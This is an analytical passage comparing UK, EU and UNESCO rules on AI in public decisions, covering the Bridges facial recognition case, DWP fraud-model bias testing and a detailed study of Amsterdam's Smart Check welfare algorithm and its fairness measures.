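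Guidance is only the regulator's opinion of the law. *Automated decision making* (Vaswani and Leiu, 2026) explains that the ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations in force since 12 May 2026. Courts must take a statutory code into account where relevant, though breaking it is not in itself an offence. A British rule on how much explanation a refused applicant should get is most likely to appear in this code.

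### The Equality Act and the equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination in England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has its own laws. The act protects nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation.

This is a closed list, so judges can't add to it. It includes sexual orientation and gender reassignment, which governments kept out of the Recommendation, but leaves out language, political opinion and social origin, which the Recommendation includes. Some of the omitted characteristics are partly protected in other ways. For example, software that marks down unusual English may disadvantage people of a particular ethnic origin, and an employer would have to justify that as a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".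 A worker from a poor family who speaks standard English has no similar protection for their social origin.

The Equality Act 2010 covers shops, banks and landlords as well as employers, for nearly all nine protected characteristics. A disabled customer whom a bank's software rejects because of her disability can sue in Britain, whereas under the EU directives her claim would depend on national law. Older customers have weaker protection, because financial firms may treat people differently by age if they assess the risk using relevant information from a reasonably reliable source. A 70-year-old borrower, whom the EU directives don't protect, would therefore often lose a claim in Britain too.

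Public bodies are also subject to the public sector equality duty, which has no close equivalent in EU law. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty binds ministries, councils, schools, hospitals, police forces and regulators, and it covers decisions to buy or use AI, according to the EHRC's *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies*.

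The duty to have due regard requires a public body to consider how a decision affects equality, but it doesn't require a particular result. If a council studies a tool, finds that it disadvantages disabled residents and has good reasons to use it anyway, it has probably met the duty, though it may still be liable for indirect discrimination. The body has to consider these effects before it decides, and it can't delegate that to a supplier.

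### Bridges v South Wales Police

A leading British case on AI and rights began on 21 December 2017, when Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, walked past a South Wales Police van in Cardiff that was scanning the faces of passers-by. He encountered the cameras again the following March at a protest outside an arms fair, though the police had no reason to look for him.

The cameras picked faces out of the crowd, up to 50 a second. Software turned each face into a set of numbers and compared it with the faces on a watchlist, which included more than 900 people on the first of those days. If two faces were similar enough, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to approach the person. The system deleted the data of everyone else almost at once.

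Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds, two on privacy and one on equality.

On privacy, the judges applied the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts can enforce under the Human Rights Act 1998. Any interference with this right must be "in accordance with the law". The scanning did not meet this requirement because the rules left too much to individual officers, who could put almost anyone on a watchlist, including people merely of possible interest, and nothing limited where they could park the van. The force's data protection impact assessment was defective because it wrongly assumed that the scanning was compatible with the right to private life.

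Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and they refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. British law is furthest from the Recommendation on this point. The objection to "mass surveillance" in paragraph 26 is about scale, and a court that won't add up small intrusions has difficulty taking scale into account.

On equality, the force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that this didn't excuse the police from their own duty. Having an officer check every match wasn't enough either, since people also misidentify faces. No one had proved that the software was biased, but the force had still failed in its duty because it hadn't tried to find out.

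The judgment is a good argument for general laws. It applied the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018 to a technology that none of them mentions, and it held the police to much the same standards as paragraph 11 of the Recommendation. But the case took almost three years, needed the backing of the campaign group Liberty, and left the police free to resume using the technology once they had rewritten their rules.

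### Facial recognition since the judgment

In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance on who may go on a facial recognition watchlist and where officers may use the cameras. The following year, the National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police used. At stricter settings, it found no significant difference in error rates between ethnic groups. At looser settings, the software wrongly matched more Black people.

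With rules in place, police forces in England and Wales scanned about 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition cameras in 2024, roughly twice as many as the year before. Parliament has never debated a statute that says when they may do this. The police decide when to deploy the cameras, while in the EU a court or an independent authority must normally approve each search in advance.

In December 2025 the Home Office consulted the public on a dedicated legal framework to replace a mixture of common law powers, general statutes and guidance. That month it also emerged that the laboratory had found a serious problem with a different tool, which police use to search their national database for a face in a photograph. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the test database produced a false match in 0.04% of cases for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.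 The equality duty that Bridges had established in court five years earlier hadn't prevented this, though it gave the government a strong reason to replace the software.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights still listed the scanning of faces in public places among its main concerns in September 2026.

### The transparency records

The UK's most original contribution on transparency is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The government published the first version in November 2021, the month UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. Each record gives a short, plain description for the public, then lists the tool's owner, purpose, data, supplier and risks, and the role of staff. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly.

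The public can learn from a record like this that a system exists, which a rejected applicant can't discover from her letter. But the record doesn't show her whether the system was used in her case, so it doesn't give her the notice that paragraph 38 calls for.

The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, found 33 records in January 2025. Departments have added more since, but 33 was very few after almost a year. A 2023 National Audit Office survey had found that more than a third of 87 government bodies were already using AI, many of them for more than one purpose.

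The UK approach has three main gaps. No one can fine a department that publishes nothing. Councils and police forces, which make many of the decisions that matter most to individuals, can choose whether to take part. And departments may leave out information on grounds such as national security or fraud prevention, which are often the purposes of the most intrusive systems. Glitch's *UK Public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, the charity's response to the Public Accounts Committee's report, calls for clear red lines and scrutiny by regulators as well as transparency.

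### The fairness analysis of a benefit fraud model

The best-documented British example of testing for bias became public through a freedom of information request. It concerns Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for a repayable advance. Some people have claimed advances under false identities, so the Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to score the requests for risk, and staff examine those rated riskiest.

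The department analysed the model's fairness in February 2024. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a partly blacked-out copy, and The Guardian reported on it that December. The analysis covered age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found statistically significant disparities for all four. The model selected some groups for checks more often than others, and the accuracy of its selections varied between groups.

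The published text doesn't show which ages or nationalities fared worse, or by how much. "Statistically significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With hundreds of thousands of requests, even a tiny gap would be statistically significant, so the model might have wrongly picked out one group slightly more often than another or several times as often. The department had a reason for secrecy, since fraudsters could learn which details to invent, but it could have published the size of the gaps without naming the groups.

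The department concluded that there was no immediate concern about discrimination because a member of staff always makes the final decision. Human review is only a partial safeguard. A careful official can correct a wrong flag, but can't undo the delay for someone who asked for an advance because she had no money, and will never see the people the model should have flagged but didn't.

The analysis also left out race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, pregnancy and gender reassignment, in part because a shortage of sensitive data makes such tests difficult. The National Audit Office had reported in 2023 that the department had limited ability to test for unfair effects, partly because claimants often skip the optional questions about their characteristics.

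Even so, the department has done more than most governments by testing a real system on real people and recording unwelcome results. Paragraph 53 of the Recommendation calls for assessments to be open to the public where appropriate, but a charity had to request this one.

### The case for flexibility

The government has several good arguments for its approach, and the best is the EU's experience. The EU passed a detailed statute and then had to postpone its main duties to December 2027, while British data protection and equality law applied to hiring software throughout. For an applicant rejected in December 2026, the Equality Act is more useful than duties that start a year later, though EU applicants also have equality law.

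Judges can also apply general laws to new systems without amendment, as they did in the Bridges case. The ICO published draft guidance less than two months after the new rules on automated decisions took effect.

Reynolds argues that the UK depends on the United States for the most advanced AI systems, and he fears that stricter rules would make them harder to obtain. There is some evidence for this. In 2024, Apple and Meta both held back AI features from the EU and blamed its regulations. But the rules they complained about concerned competition and data protection, not AI, and the features reached the EU the next year.

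Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has kept the option of legislation open. In a letter to MPs, he wrote that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions" (Narayan, 2026). Three weeks later he told the House of Commons that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government's critics have made a similar argument.

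### The case against

After an inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated the regulators. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

Its most convincing point is that equality and data protection law mostly apply to the organisation that uses a system, such as a small employer or a council. The company that built the system often knows far more about its faults and can use contracts to pass on the liability. In Bridges, for example, the police were at fault for not testing software whose training data the manufacturer wouldn't show them. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem by giving providers separate duties, but UK law has nothing comparable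 for most software.

The committee's 20 recommendations would change that. They include a duty on developers to look for and prevent harm, and a ban on inferring people's emotions (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). But Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, did not present the EU's approach as a model, saying that nowhere in the world has an approach "that is fit for purpose" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

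The government replied on 20 November, six days late. Business Quarter reported that the reply stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Its argument depends on those regulators having enough money and technical expertise, and the committee had already found them short of both. Campaigners complained to Burnham about the "continued failure to deliver human rights-based AI regulation" in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The group published the letter on 1 December, but the text still describes the government's reply as overdue.

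## What would all three ask of one welfare-fraud system?

In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check, a machine learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had spent years trying to make the model fair, but it ended the project because it could not be sure it had succeeded. The Recommendation, EU law and UK law would probably all have allowed the trial. They differ most on whether the city has to justify using AI at all, and on what an investigated applicant would learn about it.

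### What the city built

The Dutch government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles for childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The city gave unusual access to MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint story, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is the fullest account.

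In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and visit the home unannounced, and the payment may come late. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

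The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up, so officials can see how much each input contributed to a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

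Three employees dealt with a flagged application, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government website that lists public algorithms. The first checked whether the application needed investigating, the second investigated it, and the third decided on the benefit.

### The experts approved, but the recipients objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. It also carried out a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment.

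In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop. According to the city's summary on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the council gave three reasons. It considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It found it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications, which it put at about 3%. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

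The city reduced the number of inputs and removed age, but continued the project. It told city councillors about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it planned to start. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, later also recommended ending the project. He thought the city had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

### How the city tested and corrected the model

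The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the investigators' prejudices along with their skill. Investigators had found more than half of these cases worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

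These comparisons depend on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the city's original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people without errors wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

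The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the second. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That measure understates the gap for honest applicants. It divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides them only by the people without errors. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data had made no significant error, against 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch figure was 1.3 times as high as the Dutch one by the city's measure, but 1.7 times as high by the false positive rate.

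The city corrected the model by reweighting the training data. It gave past cases with errors less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases without errors. Characteristics common among non-Western applicants then looked less suspicious, although the model never received anyone's nationality. On the old applications, the gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

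The correction widened two disparities that the city had not looked for. The gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as the mathematics of conflicting fairness measures would predict. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and this difference increased, but the city had not tested for parenthood.

### What happened in the live pilot

The city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between spring and summer 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, a reversal of both earlier gaps. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and Lighthouse Reports found it hardly any better than the old process at picking out applications with real errors.

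The city described the results more favourably on its research website, reporting that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gave no figures there, while the journalists published their figures and code, so their account is safer to rely on for the model's performance.

The model probably flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data were suspect, while in practice few are. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 40 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 49 wrongly flagged. Even an unbiased model would produce a gap of nine or more about one time in three. The real numbers may differ,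 but a trial of this size could not show convincingly either that the model was fair or that it was unfair.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because he could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

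### The same system under three sets of rules

The table applies each regime as it stands in December 2026. The last column covers a hypothetical British council that uses the same model to check applications for help with council tax.

| Question | The Recommendation | EU law | UK law, for a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it be used at all? | Only if the city can justify using AI and this method (26, 57) | Yes, probably as a high-risk system | Yes, if the council has a legal power and any intrusion on privacy is proportionate |
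| Which data? | Data with a valid legal basis; extra care for sensitive data, including social condition (33, 73, 74) | Data necessary for a public task; sensitive data only under an exception | Almost the same as in the EU |
| Notice to applicants | To everyone, whenever AI informed a decision (38) | A general privacy notice; individual notice from December 2027 | A general privacy notice; individual notice only if staff aren't meaningfully involved |
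| Reasons and human review | Both, if the decision affects rights (38) | Explanation and review now only if the selection counts as an automated decision | Review only if staff aren't meaningfully involved |
| Bias testing | "All reasonable efforts" against biased outcomes (29) | Duty to look for and address bias from December 2027 | Equality duty to find out whether the model may disadvantage some groups |
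| Prior assessment | Ethical impact assessment, including privacy (50, 72) | Data protection assessment; fundamental rights assessment from December 2027 | Data protection assessment and consideration of equality |
| Remedy | "Effective remedy", left to national law (29) | Complaint, court action, compensation | Complaint, court action, compensation |
| Who can enforce? | Nobody | Data protection authority and courts; market surveillance authority for the AI Act | ICO, EHRC and courts |

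The dates in the EU column apply to a new system. If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check running without major changes, the high-risk duties would have applied only from August 2030, the deadline for public authorities' existing systems. The city would have had both sets of duties, because it both developed and used the model.

### Does the city have to justify using AI?

Under paragraph 57 of the Recommendation, a public authority should first ask whether AI is appropriate, and under paragraph 26 the method needs rigorous scientific foundations. The early tests arguably met that standard, but the pilot did not. According to the journalists' figures, the model was about as good as the caseworkers it was meant to replace, so the city had a reason under the Recommendation to stop even if the model had treated every group alike.

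EU law has no such test. The ban on social scoring probably doesn't cover Smart Check, because the model used information about assets, income and housing, which is relevant to a welfare claim. The ban on predicting crimes from someone's profile is also unlikely to apply, since the model looked for incorrect applications, many of them honest mistakes.

The closest equivalent in EU and UK law is the requirement that a public body process only the personal data *necessary* for its task. A model that finds no more errors than a caseworker is hard to call necessary. Courts can also apply the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, the same right that Bridges relied on against South Wales Police. But someone has to bring such a case, usually after the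 system is in use, whereas under the Recommendation the city should answer the question before it starts.

### What would an investigated applicant find out?

The model might flag a woman's application. An investigator would visit her flat and find nothing wrong, but her first payment would arrive three weeks late.

Under paragraph 38, the city should tell her that software informed the decision to investigate her. If the delay affected her rights, she should also learn the reasons and be able to put her case to someone who can correct the decision. The reasons would have been easy to give with Smart Check, because the city could have told her exactly how many points came from, say, her number of registered addresses.

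In the EU in 2026, her position depends on whether choosing her for investigation was an automated decision. The city said in its register entry that it made no automated decisions, because its employees checked every flag. That is a good argument about the benefit, which a person decided, but a weaker one about the investigation. The EU Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it, so much would depend on how often the first employee overruled the model. The city did train staff not to trust the model too much. A judge would also have to find that an investigation affects people significantly, and a home visit and a late payment plausibly do.

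Dutch officials were themselves unsure whether similar tools for tax returns and benefit claims involved automated decisions. The state's lawyer concluded that they might well, and the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, then answered a request for advice in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A later motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, called on the government to always inform people when risk selection had been partly automated. That would bring Dutch practice close to paragraph 38.

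The British applicant would learn least. A council that used three employees, as Amsterdam did, could show meaningful human involvement, so it would owe her none of the four safeguards for automated decisions. She could still challenge a refusal of the benefit, but she would probably not know that the investigation had involved a model. If the council instead left the choice entirely to the software, which it could do as long as it used no sensitive data, it would have to provide all four safeguards, and she would learn more.

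### Which errors are acceptable?

Amsterdam did nearly everything the Recommendation's principles call for. It chose an explainable model, assessed the risks, described the system in public, consulted the people affected, and tested for bias. These steps did not settle whether it is worse to wrongly investigate too many women or too many foreigners, or how large a gap between groups the city could accept.

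The law doesn't settle this either, partly because the three regimes protect different groups. The EU's race equality directive doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality, which the city used to correct its model, though a gap between nationalities may still amount to indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. The British Equality Act counts nationality as part of race. None of the three lists parenthood, although software that wrongly flags full-time parents will often disadvantage women. De Zwart pointed out that a model corrected for migration background could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain neighbourhoods.

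Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of Amsterdam's city council, thought the city's "many protocols" had obscured questions such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. Those are political questions, and she said the answer is "something you cannot put into a checkbox". She is right, but a city can at least put the choice to a vote. Amsterdam's officials chose the input data and the fairness measure before they told the councillors about the pilot.

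Outside scrutiny worked better, although EU privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its records of real applicants. The journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this was the first such arrangement the newsroom knew of. An auditor could use the same method under the AI Act, which bars organisations from sharing the sensitive data they use to test for bias. But this method requires trust in the organisation that runs the tests, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

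### When recipients object to the purpose

The Participation Council and the city both appealed to proportionality. The city argued that a better model would mean fewer needless investigations. The council argued that the city shouldn't run every applicant's data through a model to find the 3% who were committing fraud. The city was comparing Smart Check with caseworkers who already screened everyone, while the council was comparing it with a welfare office that trusted recipients more. Paragraph 26 doesn't specify which comparison is correct.

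The Recommendation favours consulting the people affected but gives them no veto. In Amsterdam, the people consulted improved the model but could not stop it. EU and British law also allow a public body to hear objections and still proceed. This may be unavoidable, since any group that a government inspects has an interest in opposing inspections, while taxpayers have an interest in their being carried out. But a consultation that only covers how to build a system can't be fair to people who don't want the system at all.

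A better complaints procedure would not satisfy them. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted it. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) gives applicants, officials and judges arguments for challenging state risk profiling itself. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would instead allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

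De Zwart proposed that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a model would also process the data of poor residents, so the privacy question would remain. But if it made a mistake, someone would get an unnecessary letter, which is much easier to justify than an unannounced visit.

### The case for continuing

Several people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The trial was small, the threshold was easy to adjust, and the team knew more about its system's errors than most public bodies know about theirs.

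Their best argument is that stopping was not neutral, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but didn't think this was a reason to automate it.

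Amsterdam also set a stricter standard than any of the three regimes by requiring certainty that the model did not discriminate, which no system or caseworker could provide. The Recommendation calls for reasonable efforts, the AI Act for appropriate measures, and the British equality duty for due regard. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible, and that one can only really establish it after it has happened.

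The supporters are right about the double standard, but their case for another live pilot is weaker. The model was not clearly better at finding errors, so applicants would have borne the risk of a further trial with little prospect of benefit. The city could instead have repeated its earlier test, in which experts re-examined flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants, until it had enough cases to tell bias from chance. It could also have used its findings about caseworkers to retrain them, which requires no algorithm.
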